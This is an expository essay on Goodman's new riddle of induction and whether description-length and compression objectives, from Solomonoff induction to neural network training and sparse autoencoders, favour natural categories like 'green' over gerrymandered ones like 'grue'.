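# When compression objectives favour gerrymandered categories over natural ones

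## What are gerrymandered categories, and what does it mean to compress data?

A gerrymandered category includes or excludes cases in a way that looks arbitrary, given what its members share. The term comes from politics, where it describes electoral districts drawn to include some voters and exclude others. The ordinary category "words that start with S" becomes gerrymandered if it leaves out the word *short*. Members of a natural category share much beyond the trait that defines it, so what we learn about a few of them tends to hold for the rest. For example, a chemist who measures the melting point of one sample of pure copper learns something about all pure copper. Philosophers disagree about whether a category's naturalness is a feature of the world or depends on who is doing the sorting.

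Several theories of learning, and the training methods behind today's AI models, reward short descriptions in some way. Exceptions take extra words to state, so a learner of this kind often settles on natural categories over gerrymandered ones, but not always. The background to this problem is a puzzle about induction that the American philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in the mid-twentieth century, and some simple arithmetic about message length.

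### Grue and the new riddle of induction

Induction means drawing general conclusions from examined cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* introduces Goodman's puzzle about induction with two examples. A piece of copper that conducts electricity gives some support to the claim that all copper conducts electricity, but a man in a room who is a third son gives no support to the claim that all the men in the room are third sons. Grammar cannot explain the difference, because both claims generalize from one case to all cases. Goodman called claims like the one about copper lawlike. Their instances confirm them, and they also support conclusions about cases that never arise, for example that this wooden spoon would conduct electricity if it were copper. The claim about third sons does not support the conclusion that a stranger who walked into the room would have to be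 a third son.

Which claims are lawlike, then? Goodman showed how hard it is to say by inventing a new predicate. Fix some future time t. The definition runs:

> A thing is *grue* if and only if it is green and someone examines it before time t, or it is blue and nobody examines it before t.

A green emerald that a jeweller examines before t is grue. An emerald that stays in the ground until after t is grue only if it is blue. It may have been blue all along, so nothing has to change colour to be grue.

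Suppose a gemmologist has examined many emeralds, all before t, and found every one green. Each of these observations would still be true if "grue" replaced "green". The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, and if instances alone confirm a generalisation, it confirms both to the same degree. But the first generalisation implies that the next emerald dug up after t will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue. The same problem arises if t is any other future time or if another colour replaces blue. Another of Goodman's examples is "emerose", which applies to emeralds examined before t and to roses examined later. For almost any prediction, somebody could construct a predicate that supports it and fits every observation so far.

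Goodman called this the new riddle of induction to distinguish it from the old one, which the Scottish philosopher David Hume posed in the eighteenth century. Hume asked what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. As Scorzato (2025) explains in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, Goodman grants that no such justification exists, and asks instead why people consider some conjectures legitimate and others, based on the same data, out of the question. The new riddle therefore concerns assumptions that people already make but cannot state.

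A predicate that passes the test is called *projectible*, meaning that its observed instances support predictions about unobserved ones. Goodman explains why "green" is projectible and "grue" is not by how the words have been used. People have often made predictions using "green" and other words that pick out the same things, but hardly anyone has made them using "grue". In his term, "green" is better *entrenched*. When two conflicting hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, the one with the better entrenched predicate overrides the other. A hypothesis is projectible if it has some instances in its favour and none against it, if some cases remain unexamined, and if every conflicting hypothesis is overridden by a better entrenched one. If two such rivals conflict and neither is better entrenched, Goodman's rules select neither. The rules still allow new vocabulary, because a new word can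 inherit entrenchment from a suitably related older one.

This is plausible as a description of what people do. But it doesn't explain why "green" rather than "grue" acquired the long record, and Goodman did not think there was an explanation. It also offers little help with a learner for which nothing is entrenched yet, such as a neural network before training. Scorzato reports that seventy years after Goodman's book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, no solution has won wide acceptance and many philosophers doubt that one is possible, although he proposes one himself.

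### Description length and the two-part code

A learner without a history might rank hypotheses by description length, which is the number of bits (binary digits) needed to state something in a given description language. The language may be a programming language, a code book or any other scheme that the writer and reader share.

Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, illustrates data compression with three strings of 10,000 binary digits. One is the block 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a one-line program can print. Another comes from tosses of a fair coin, and with overwhelming probability no program much shorter than the string itself can print it. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s, in no evident order, and a code that exploits the imbalance needs roughly 7,200 bits to describe it. Any regularity in data allows a shorter description,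 so the more a learner can compress the data, the more regularity it has found. Grünwald therefore treats learning as a form of compression.

The minimum description length principle (MDL), which the information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, turns this into a rule for choosing hypotheses. In its simplest version, a two-part code, the sender first states a hypothesis H in L(H) bits and then uses H to state the data D in L(D|H) bits. The best hypothesis minimizes the sum L(H) + L(D|H). In curve fitting, for example, a straight line through scattered points takes few bits to state but leaves large errors, which the sender must then spell out. A curve through every point leaves no errors but takes many bits to state. The sum is usually smallest for a fairly simple curve with small errors.

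As a toy example, suppose that a sender and receiver share a list of 16 templates for describing strings of 0s and 1s. Naming a template takes 4 bits, because 2⁴ = 16. One template is "copy the string that follows" and another is "repeat one symbol". Stating the string's length takes 7 bits, which is enough for any length up to 127. The sender wants to send a string of 100 ones.

| Hypothesis | Cost of the hypothesis | Cost of the data, given the hypothesis | Total |
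|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the string that follows | 4 bits (template) | 107 bits (7 for the length, 100 for the symbols) | 111 bits |
| Repeat the symbol 1 | 5 bits (4 for the template, 1 for the symbol) | 7 bits (length) | 12 bits |

Adding one bit to the hypothesis shortens the description of the data by 100 bits. For a run of only three ones, the same rule would shorten the total by two bits, so a rule's benefit grows with the amount of data it covers. The length of the run counts as data here because the rule doesn't specify where the run stops. *Meaningful Information* divides a string of alternating 0s and 1s in the same way, with the pattern as the regular part and the number of repetitions as the remainder.

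### The simplicity prior

Description lengths correspond to probabilities. Before any data arrive, a simplicity prior gives each hypothesis a probability proportional to 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the length of its description in bits, so each additional bit halves the probability. Using the two-part code is nearly equivalent to using this prior, because the hypothesis with the smallest total length also has the highest probability given the data.

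A grue-like hypothesis also fits the run of 100 ones. Suppose that a third template in the list is "repeat one symbol up to a given position, then switch to the other". The hypothesis "1 up to position 100, and 0 after that" takes 12 bits (4 for the template, 1 for the symbol and 7 for the position), while "repeat the symbol 1" takes 5. Both fit the run perfectly, but they predict different 101st symbols. The simplicity prior favours the plain rule by 2⁷, or 128 to 1. More observations don't change these odds as long as both hypotheses give them the same probability, and the same is true of green and grue at any time before t. The switch takes 7 extra bits here because the toy language has no short name for it, and in a language with different templates the switching rule could be the shorter one.

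The mathematician Ray Solomonoff took the idea to its limit in 1964. His description language is that of a universal computer, a machine that can imitate any other. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) presents the scheme in its modern form. Suppose the machine is given random bits as its program. A string's probability is the chance that the machine's output begins with that string. To calculate it, one adds up 2⁻ᴸ for every program that produces the string, where L is the program's length, leaving out any program that merely extends a shorter one already counted. Strings with short programs get most of the probability. Nobody can carry out the calculation in full, because no procedure finds the shortest program for every string. Solomonoff's reasoner is therefore an ideal, and practical versions of MDL use less expressive description languages in which the minimum can be found.

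### Prediction as compression

The data half of the two-part code can also be understood in terms of probability. If a hypothesis gives the data the probability P(D|H), then the best code based on that hypothesis describes the data in −log₂ P(D|H) bits, to within a fraction of a bit, so more probable data get shorter descriptions. When a predictor forecasts a string one symbol at a time, each symbol takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the predictor gave it, and these lengths add up to the description length of the whole string. For the run of 100 ones, a predictor that always gives even odds needs 100 bits. One that gives each next 1 a probability of 0.99 needs about 1.5 bits for the entire run, though it would need 6.6 bits for any single 0.

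Training a model to predict text amounts to training it to compress text. A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Measured in base 2, that average is the number of bits per token that a file-compression program would need if it used the model's probabilities. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half takes 1 bit, and a token to which it gave 1 in 1,024 takes 10.

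The equivalence is incomplete because the training loss measures only L(D|H), the length of the encoded text given the model. It omits L(H), the length of the model's own description, which could be enormous for a network with billions of weights. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a prequential code avoids this problem. A sender, Alice, wants to transmit the labels of a set of training examples to a receiver, Bob, who already has the examples. They agree beforehand on the network's design, its starting weights and the training procedure. Alice encodes the first batch of labels using the untrained network's probabilities and sends it to Bob. Both then train on that batch, arrive at the same weights, and use them to code the next batch, repeating this until all the labels are sent. Bob ends up with the labels and a copy of the trained network,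 although Alice never sends any weights.

The total is larger than the number of bits needed to encode the labels with the finished network, and Yang and colleagues treat the surplus as the number of bits needed to describe the model. The surplus is larger for a network that has to memorise example after example than for one that learns the pattern from a few early batches. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small labelled pictures, the surplus had correlations above 0.9 with the networks' generalisation error. These networks were image classifiers, not language models, but the definition of the code does not depend on the kind of data.

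A similar calculation limits how much a simplicity prior can increase a learner's prediction loss. Sterkenburg gives the proof for a learner that averages the forecasts of many predictors, starting each with a fixed weight and shifting weight towards those that do well. On any sequence, the learner's total loss exceeds that of any one predictor by at most minus the logarithm of that predictor's starting weight. With weights of 2⁻ᴸ, the excess is at most L bits. If the switching rule in the toy example turned out to be the true one, a learner who had favoured "repeat the symbol 1" would lose at most 12 bits by doing so, however long the string.

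### Features

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called its activations. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in those numbers, often as a direction. The list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number, and the further the point lies along the direction, the more strongly the property is present. Features form during training and are not written in by programmers, so researchers have to find them afterwards.

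A language model might have a direction in its activations for "this word starts with S". To check, a researcher can run many words through the network and measure how far each word's activations extend along that direction, which shows where the category's boundary falls. If *sand*, *seven* and *silver* score high but *short* scores near zero, the direction marks out a gerrymandered category, even if another part of the network registers that *short* starts with S.

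### Where the pressure for short descriptions acts

Whether pressure for short descriptions produces categories with odd exceptions may depend on the setting, because the pressure can act in at least three places and penalizes different things in each.

An ideal reasoner applies the compression objective through its prior. It counts the full length of every hypothesis and makes no calculation errors, so if it favours a gerrymandered category, the cause must be either the description language or the data.

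When a network is trained, the loss rewards short descriptions of the data, but any preference among hypotheses has to come from the network's design and the way it learns. *Compressibility Measures Complexity (2025)* treats the design as an implicit prior. Roughly, the larger the share of all possible weight settings that give nearly the same behaviour, the shorter the code for that behaviour. Some evidence suggests that this prior favours simplicity. Sterkenburg discusses a 2025 experiment by Mingard and colleagues in which small networks with randomly chosen weights computed simple functions far more often than complicated ones. He finds the result interesting but objects to reading it as an approximation of Solomonoff's prior, because the networks matched one particular measure of simplicity among many.

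The pressure also acts in the tools that researchers use to interpret a network. A sparse autoencoder, for example, rewrites a network's activations as a sum of learned components, and its training rewards using few of them at a time. An objective of this kind can leave some of the complexity unmeasured. Yang and colleagues recall a case from work on the information bottleneck, a theory in which a representation counts as compressed when it retains little information about the input. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues constructed an encoder, the part of a network that turns inputs into representations, that had memorised the right answer for every training example. Its representations still counted as compressed by the theory's original measure, because that measure ignored the complexity of the encoder, where the memorised answers were stored.

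## Does preferring the shortest description rule out grue?

Goodman argued that whether a preference for short descriptions favours green over grue depends on which words are basic, and that a different choice of basic words reverses the result. He was answering the obvious objection that "all emeralds are grue" takes longer to state than "all emeralds are green", because "green" is one word while the definition of "grue" needs two colours and a date. On this view, a learner who prefers short descriptions will choose green, whatever the history of the two words. The toy language in the last section seems to support the objection, since its switching rule was longer than its plain one, but those lengths depend on the templates chosen for that language.

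### Goodman's symmetry argument

Goodman gave grue a companion:

> A thing is *bleen* if and only if it is blue and someone examines it before time t, or it is green and nobody examines it before t.

Some people might have "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words and no words for green or blue. A visitor who wanted to explain "green" to them would have to say that a thing is green if and only if it is grue and someone examines it before t, or it is bleen and nobody examines it before t. This is accurate, because a grue thing examined before t is green, and so is a bleen thing that nobody examines before t. It also has the same form as the definition of grue, with the colour words swapped. For these people "green" is the predicate that mentions a date, so if the visitor objects to "grue" because its definition mentions a date, they can object to "green" for the same reason.

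If the visitor objects that green emeralds found before and after t are the same colour and grue ones are not, the grue speakers can reply with their own notion of "same colour", by which any two grue emeralds match regardless of when they are found. Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, considers this symmetry the only novelty in the riddle, since it was already known that a pattern can continue in many ways. He thinks grue would have been a short-lived gimmick without the symmetry.

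Suppose that in both languages a basic colour word takes 5 bits and a time clause ("if someone examines it before t, and otherwise") takes 20. We can leave out the words "all emeralds are", which take the same number of bits in both. An English speaker states the green hypothesis with one colour word, for 5 bits. The grue hypothesis becomes "green if someone examines it before t, and otherwise blue", which takes two colour words and a time clause, or 5 + 20 + 5 = 30 bits. For a grue speaker, the grue hypothesis takes 5 bits and the green hypothesis takes 30.

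| Hypothesis | Length with "green" and "blue" as basic words | Length with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words |
|---|---|---|
| All emeralds are green | 5 bits | 30 bits |
| All emeralds are grue | 30 bits | 5 bits |

Under a simplicity prior, a gap of 25 bits becomes odds of 2²⁵, or about 34 million, to 1. The English speaker starts with those odds in favour of green and the grue speaker with the same odds in favour of grue, although both correctly prefer the shortest description. Examining emeralds before t can't reduce their disagreement, because both hypotheses predict the same observations until then.

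The problem can also come from how observations are recorded. Suppose one gemmologist writes 1 for each green emerald and 0 for each blue one, while a colleague writes 1 for grue and 0 for bleen. Until t their records are the same run of ones, and a learner that uses the toy language from the last section will predict another 1 from either. For an emerald first examined after t, that 1 means green in the first record and blue in the second. The description language therefore has to include the code for the observations as well as the code for the hypotheses.

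Norton accepts that the symmetry is possible but thinks it rarely holds, because other facts usually distinguish green from grue. Suppose the grue speakers have ordinary words for wavelengths of light, which take 12 bits each, and want to predict what a spectrometer will show. The hypothesis that all emeralds reflect mainly one wavelength takes 12 bits. The hypothesis that they reflect one wavelength if someone examines them before t, and another otherwise, takes 12 + 20 + 12 = 44 bits. To restore the symmetry, the grue speakers would need wavelength words that also change their meaning at t, then similar words for the spectrometer's parts, and eventually for the rest of science.

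Norton compares two sciences related in this way to physicists' descriptions from two frames of reference in steady relative motion, which contain the same sentences with different labels. He argues that the two sciences would very probably describe the same facts, and that nobody could express any remaining difference. A theory of induction should not have to provide a way to choose between them.

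Norton's account gives a good reason to doubt that grue and green are on a par in practice, but it is less help if description length alone is supposed to settle the matter. A simplicity prior works with any vocabulary, including one that has date-dependent colour words and ordinary wavelength words, and in that vocabulary the grue hypothesis still has a shorter description than the green one. In Norton's account, knowledge about light and emeralds breaks the tie, and the learner must already have that knowledge in some form.

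### The invariance theorem

Defenders of description length reply that a hypothesis cannot be much longer in one language than in another if each can define the other's words. The English speaker can begin a message with a dictionary that defines "grue" and "bleen" at 30 bits each, and then write as a grue speaker would. Ignoring punctuation, the English speaker therefore never needs more than 60 bits beyond what the grue speaker needs to state a hypothesis, and the same limit applies in the other direction. Word-by-word translation would add 25 bits for every colour word, but the dictionary adds its 60 bits only once, however long the text that follows.

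The invariance theorem extends this to computers. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x on a universal computer U, written K_U(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x. For any two universal computers U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c.

The proof puts an interpreter, a program that lets U run anything written for V, in front of the shortest program for x on V. The constant c is the length of the interpreter, which depends on the two machines but not on x. An interpreter for U that runs on V gives a similar limit in the other direction. Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin found the theorem independently in the 1960s. *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2016) quotes Kolmogorov's description of the resulting measure as "almost invariant".

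The choice of machine matters little to a learner with unlimited data. An extra 1,000 bits amounts to one bit per symbol for a string of 1,000 symbols, but only a thousandth of a bit per symbol for a string of a million. The probabilities that two Solomonoff priors give to the same string never differ by more than a fixed factor, and their predictions converge as the data accumulate. Leike and Hutter (2015) state in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that if some program generates the sequence, the number of wrong predictions is at most a multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, so changing the machine changes this limit only by a constant.

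The grue speaker benefits too, once t has passed. Suppose both hypotheses allow for one mistaken colour report in a hundred. Each green emerald first examined after t then multiplies the odds for green over grue by 99. Four such emeralds multiply them by about 96 million, which is enough to overturn a prior of 34 million to 1 in favour of grue.

Even in theory, convergence is guaranteed only with probability 1, not on every sequence. Sterkenburg notes that for any two Solomonoff predictors, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge.

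A more serious limitation is that the theorem assumes the two machines are fixed before the data grow. In Goodman's riddle, the data are already fixed as the emeralds examined so far, and the language is still open. Sterkenburg points out that the difference between a particular string's complexities on two machines can then be arbitrarily large. Before t, the odds of 34 million to 1 are the same whether the gemmologist has examined ten emeralds or ten million. After t, somebody can propose a language whose basic words switch at a later date.

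The limit on errors has the same weakness. Leike and Hutter observe that a Solomonoff predictor makes at most about as many errors as the shortest program for the sequence has bits. If that program is longer than m bits, this limit allows an error on every one of the first m symbols.

### A machine for any prediction

For any finite data and any prediction about what comes next, there are infinitely many universal machines whose simplicity prior makes that prediction the best guess. For data D and the prediction that the next symbol is 0, one such machine, V, can be built from an ordinary universal computer U. V starts by reading the first seven bits of its program. If all seven are 0, V runs the rest of the program exactly as U would. Otherwise, V prints D followed by 0s forever.

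V is universal, because every program for U also runs on V with seven 0s added to the front. But only one random program in 128 begins with seven 0s, so the Solomonoff prior based on V gives D followed by a 0 a probability of at least 127/128. A learner who uses this prior and has seen D will therefore expect a 0 next with at least 99.2 per cent confidence. Changing one line of V's design would make the learner expect a 1 instead. A version of V that reads eight or more bits instead of seven would still lead the learner to expect a 0.

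V looks rigged because its designer wrote the data into it, but if D is a long run of 1s, that takes only the length of the run and a switch. V is then roughly a computer with a short built-in command for grue. Disqualifying V requires a standard beyond universality, because V is universal.

Leike and Hutter show that a bad choice of machine can do more lasting harm when the learner also acts. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter proposed in 2000. It places a universal prior on all computable environments and always takes the action with the highest expected reward, where rewards lie between 0 and 1. For any computable policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions that a program could follow, Leike and Hutter describe an environment that matches the forecasts of an ordinary universal prior as long as the agent keeps to the policy, and gives zero reward forever once the agent departs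 from it. They then construct a new universal prior that gives this environment more weight than the ordinary forecasts, for example 100 times as much. They call such a prior *dogmatic*.

With those weights, AIXI's expected reward for departing from the policy is less than 0.01, so it keeps to the policy as long as the policy's expected reward is more than 0.01, however poor the policy is. While it does, the punishing environment and the ordinary forecasts agree on every observation, so the ratio between their weights stays at 100 to 1. In one of their examples, the agent is rewarded for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly. If the policy gets only every third bit right, so does AIXI, which is worse than guessing by coin toss. Another of their priors scrambles the agent's actions with random bits, so that every policy appears equally good for an agent with a fixed lifespan.

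In the grue problem, too, two hypotheses agree about everything observed so far, but the date t arrives whatever anyone does. AIXI's equivalent of t is its own first departure from the policy, which it may never make. A predictor whose forecasts don't affect what it sees next is in the safer position of the grue speaker. Extra exploration can help an agent escape the policy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts as if it were true. But Leike and Hutter warn that one agent designed to explore enough would have to take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

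### Neth's dilemma

For pure prediction, convergence is still the best answer to the charge that the choice of machine is arbitrary. Sterkenburg cites a dilemma that the philosopher Sven Neth posed for this answer in 2023. Its premises are:

1. Any two Solomonoff priors converge. With probability 1, their predictions come together as the shared data accumulate.
2. No algorithm computes any of these priors.
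3. People and AI systems can only use priors that some algorithm computes, so they have to use an approximation. They might, for example, search for short programs and stop after a fixed number of steps.
4. Every computable prior gives probability zero to some infinite sequence that a program could generate.
5. Two computable priors can rule out different sequences, and in that case nothing guarantees that their predictions will converge.

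Defenders usually answer the objection that the prior is arbitrary by saying that different priors converge, and the objection that nobody can compute it by saying that it can be approximated. Neth argues that these answers concern different priors. Convergence is guaranteed only for priors that nobody can compute, so the approximations people can actually use may disagree forever, including about whether the next emerald will be green.

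The fourth premise comes from an argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. Given any computable predictor, one can build a sequence of 0s and 1s by computing the predictor's forecast at each step and adding the symbol with the lower probability, or a 0 if the probabilities are equal. This sequence is computable, and the predictor never gives its next symbol a probability above one half.

For example, one simple predictor gives the next symbol a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) of being 1, after n symbols of which k were 1s. This probability starts at one half, so the sequence begins with 0. It then falls to one third, so the next symbol is 1, and the probability returns to one half. Repeating these steps produces 010101..., a pattern that most people would notice within a few symbols but that this predictor never learns. A predictor with "alternate" among its hypotheses would learn it,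 but Putnam's recipe produces another sequence that defeats that predictor.

The fifth premise depends on a convergence theorem that requires each prior to give positive probability to every outcome to which the other does. Any two Solomonoff priors meet this condition, because their probabilities differ by at most a fixed factor. Computable approximations may not, and two learners who use them can then move towards complete disagreement as they see the same evidence.

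### Replies to the dilemma

A defender could say that the learner's real prior is the ideal, uncomputable one, and that the computable version only approximates its values, as a pocket calculator approximates pi. The defender would then have to explain what makes the uncomputable prior the learner's own, since a computable process produces all of the learner's forecasts and actions.

Another option is to admit only approximations that agree on what is impossible. This restores convergence among them. But by Putnam's argument each one rules out some computable sequence, and since they agree, they all rule out the same ones. The defender would have to give up what made Solomonoff's proposal attractive, which was that it ruled out no computable pattern in advance.

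Solomonoff came to accept that the choice of machine is subjective. Sterkenburg's 2016 paper quotes Solomonoff's recollection that he had long thought the dependence on a machine "a serious flaw in the concept" and had looked for an objective alternative. In his later writings he treated the choice as a necessary part of a learner's prior information. This position is consistent, and it avoids the dilemma because it does not require convergence to make the choice harmless. But accepting it means conceding Goodman's point, since a learner whose prior information takes the form of a grue-like machine has made no error.

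Solomonoff also suggested that the uncomputable prior could serve as a "gold standard" for real systems to approach. Sterkenburg replies that the standard is too easy to meet. Any computable prediction method, including one that predicts blue emeralds after t, counts as an approximation to the ideal under some choice of universal machine and limit on computing time. He thinks researchers would do better to ask which assumptions their learning algorithms make and where those assumptions are appropriate.

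Sterkenburg's 2016 paper uses a theorem by Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, which shows that Solomonoff's predictors are exactly those that average over all effective hypotheses with effective weights. A hypothesis is effective if an algorithm can approximate its probabilities ever more closely from below. Choosing a universal machine therefore amounts to choosing the starting weights. Sterkenburg disputes the argument that a preference for simplicity leads to the truth because these predictors prefer simplicity and are provably reliable. He objects that the proof of reliability assumes that an effective process generates the data, and that the supposed preference for simplicity is the same assumption.

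This reading is convincing, and it means the assumption doesn't help rule out grue. If the colours of emeralds follow some computable rule, the rule could be "green" or it could be "green before t and blue after". Both are computable, so the assumption doesn't favour either of them.

In 2016 Sterkenburg saw more promise in treating effectiveness as a limit on what people can design. He suggested that if every possible prediction method must be effective, Solomonoff's predictor will eventually do as well as any of them. His 2026 chapter instead concludes that no universal prediction method exists. The predictor's forecasts are ratios of probabilities, and an algorithm can approximate the probabilities from below but not the ratios. Solomonoff's predictor therefore doesn't meet the effectiveness requirement that was supposed to define the possible methods.

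### What a fixed language settles

Once the language is fixed, including the code for the observations, a simplicity prior settles questions that Goodman's examples leave open. How to choose the language is a separate issue. Exceptions that the data actually contain are also a separate case, because stating one can save bits elsewhere in the description.

For the English speaker in the example, the odds against a switch from green to blue at one particular date are 34 million to 1. But there is a grue-like hypothesis for every date. If all 20 bits of the time clause specify the date, there are 2²⁰ possible dates, or about a million. Each of these hypotheses has a weight of 2⁻³⁰, so their combined weight is 2⁻¹⁰, compared with 2⁻⁵ for "all emeralds are green". The odds against a switch at any of the million dates are therefore only 32 to 1. The English speaker can be almost certain that the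 switch will not come at the next date, but much less certain that it will never come.

Experience affects these two judgements differently. Observations don't change the odds between green and a switch at a particular date while that date is still in the future. They do raise the odds against any switch, because each date that passes eliminates a rival if later emeralds are still green. Once half of the million dates have passed this way, those odds have doubled from 32:1 to 64:1.

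The bound on prediction loss from the last section also limits the loss from a mistake to about 30 bits. This applies to the English speaker if emeralds turn blue at t, and to the grue speaker if they stay green.

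## What could single out one description language as the right one?

Choosing a description language amounts to choosing a set of starting probabilities. Bradley (2020), in *Naturalness as a Constraint on Priors*, shows how that choice affects learning with an example of two emeralds, each either green or blue. If a learner gives each of the four possible combinations a probability of 1/4, finding that one emerald is green leaves the other equally likely to be green or blue. Suppose the learner instead favours short descriptions and gives "both green" and "both blue" a probability of 1/3 each, and the two mixed cases 1/6 each. Finding one green emerald then raises the probability that the other is green from 1/2 to 2/3.

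Now suppose the learner's basic words are "grue" and "bleen", and t falls between the two examinations. The short descriptions are "both grue" and "both bleen", which describe the mixed cases, with one green emerald and one blue. With the same preference for short descriptions, finding a green emerald lowers the probability that the next one is green from 1/2 to 1/3. To show that this learner has the wrong language, we need an objection to "grue" that a grue speaker can't also make to "green".

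### Natural properties

The philosopher David Lewis held that some properties "carve nature at its joints", meaning that they follow real divisions in the world. Dorr and Hawthorne, in *Naturalness*, give the example that, on Lewis's view, negative charge is far more natural than the property of either having a negative charge or belonging to a spoon. The perfectly natural properties are the smallest set that determines everything else, so two worlds that match in all of them match in every other way. Bradley suggests the properties of fundamental physics as plausible candidates.

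Lewis used naturalness to solve a problem about laws of nature that resembles Goodman's. He thought the laws are the theorems of whichever true system best balances simplicity and informativeness. But anyone can make a complicated system look simple by inventing a predicate F that applies to everything in worlds where the system holds and to nothing in other worlds. The system can then be stated as a single axiom, "everything is F". In 1983, Lewis proposed comparing systems only when their basic vocabulary refers to perfectly natural properties.

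Bradley applies this remedy to prior probabilities. The learner describes each hypothesis in terms of natural properties and gives higher probabilities to those with shorter descriptions. The sentence "all emeralds are grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen" means that all emeralds are green, so it becomes much shorter in natural terms. A sceptic might point out that the original sentence is as short as "all emeralds are green if examined before t, and otherwise blue", but the learner compares the hypotheses by their descriptions in natural terms.

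For this example, Bradley assumes that green and blue are perfectly natural. They would not be if only the properties of physics qualified. A definition of "green" in terms of particles would be very long, but the grue hypothesis would need that definition plus definitions of "blue" and of examining a stone, so it would probably still be longer than the green hypothesis.

Avni (2024), in *Indistinguishability as a constraint on priors*, objects that a natural vocabulary does not determine how long a description is. In a programming language similar to the usual ones, a program that prints 0s forever takes 19 characters, and one that prints twenty 0s followed by 1s forever takes 55. If the language also has a command "twentyzeros()" that prints the second sequence, printing it takes only 13 characters. Let 0 stand for green and 1 for blue. Both programs then refer only to natural colours,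 but the one that switches colour is shorter. A defender of naturalness could reply that some commands are more natural than others, but physics does not provide a list of natural commands.

It is also unclear how a learner could find out which properties are natural. Bradley assumes that a learner who knows which properties a world contains can tell by reason alone which of them are natural. Someone reading a physics textbook about a merely possible world, for example, could work out that mass is fundamental there and momentum is not. He leaves open how people do this. He also notes that his method doesn't set probabilities for worlds with different fundamental properties, such as a Newtonian world and a quantum one. This is a serious gap for a learner that starts out ignorant of physics, because it needs the natural vocabulary to weigh its hypotheses but can't discover that vocabulary without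 weighing hypotheses about physics.

Bradley treats the link between naturalness and rational belief as basic, with no further explanation, and supports it with examples such as jade. Jade is really two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which look and feel alike but have little in common at the fundamental level. Philosophers have debated whether observations of some jade support conclusions about all jade, and Bradley knows of nobody who has defended such conclusions by pointing to jade's uniform appearance. He concludes that underlying nature matters more than appearance. That seems right for people who know the chemistry, but somebody who had only seen and handled jade would have no reason to divide it in two.

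### Experiences that cannot be told apart

Avni proposes a method that needs no list of natural properties. The learner numbers its experiences in order, starting with 0. An experience it can't distinguish from an earlier one gets the same number, and a new kind gets the next unused number. Twenty-three green emeralds produce twenty-three 0s, while twenty green ones followed by three blue ones produce twenty 0s and then three 1s. The learner gives higher probabilities to simpler patterns. Calling the stones "grue" makes no difference, because the numbers depend only on which experiences seem the same to the learner.

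Under this method, creatures with different senses should make different predictions. Avni imagines Martians who can't see green or blue but hear a beep when they encounter something grue and silence when it is bleen. A Martian who has heard twenty beeps should expect more beeps, and therefore more grue things. Avni accepts this result, on the grounds that any listener who has heard twenty beeps should expect another. His method therefore doesn't show that green is a better category than grue for every learner.

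In practice, people may never have two experiences that are exactly alike. The pattern of their experiences would then be 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the simplest prediction would be that every future experience will be new, which gives no support to the belief that the sun will rise tomorrow. Avni sets this problem aside because his theory concerns ideal reasoners, but it matters for any real learner. Two photographs of the same emerald differ in many pixels, so somebody has to decide which differences to ignore. A grue speaker would ignore the difference between green before t and blue after it. Avni also acknowledges that the method needs a separate way to measure the simplicity of patterns, so a "twentyzeros()" command would be a problem here too.

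### What instruments can measure

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap wanted to allow only concepts that belong to a single sense. "Green" would qualify because it belongs to vision, while "grue" mixes vision with time. This fits the common thought that a person can see that a stone is green without knowing the date, but needs the date to tell whether it is grue. Goodman's symmetry argument suggests the reply that this takes human senses for granted, since a creature that sensed grue directly would need the date to identify green. Bradley adds that under Carnap's rule, a person who grew infrared receptors would have to change their prior probabilities, and he sees no reason why a new sense should change someone's starting beliefs about the world.

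Scorzato bases his solution on measurement instead of the senses. He accepts that people can observe grue, since a colour meter and a clock are enough, but he denies that they can measure it directly. Besides brevity, he sets three requirements for the way a theory is formulated:

1. The formulation must list its basic measurable quantities and the precision of each. Together they must be enough to define everything else that the theory treats as measurable.
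2. A single direct measurement must give a central value and a convex range of error, meaning a range without gaps or dents. A thermometer can give 20 ± 1 °C, but not "either 20 ± 1 °C or 30 ± 1 °C".
3. Two formulations express the same theory only if they are logically equivalent and their measurable quantities correspond one to one, with the same results and the same precision.

A theory's complexity is the length of its shortest formulation, in any language, that meets these requirements. If two theories are equally accurate, Scorzato's rule discards the more complex one.

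Grue fails the second requirement around time t. Suppose a gemmologist examines a new emerald within a minute of t, using a clock that is accurate only to the minute. The colour meter shows green, with a small error. The possibilities form a single rectangle on a chart of wavelength against time, but two separate pieces on a chart of grue and bleen against time, because the emerald is grue if examined just before t and bleen if examined just after. Filling the gap between the pieces would include cases that the colour meter has ruled out, such as a blue emerald just after t, and keeping only one piece would require a more precise clock.

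Scorzato argues that an instrument that measured grue directly, with the same precision as a colour meter, would require new physical laws and at least one new measurable quantity. The grue theory would still need the ordinary colour quantities for objects that stay green, so its list of assumptions would be longer. Grue also causes a practical problem long after t, because nobody can tell which emeralds in a box of green ones are grue and which are bleen without a record of when they were first examined.

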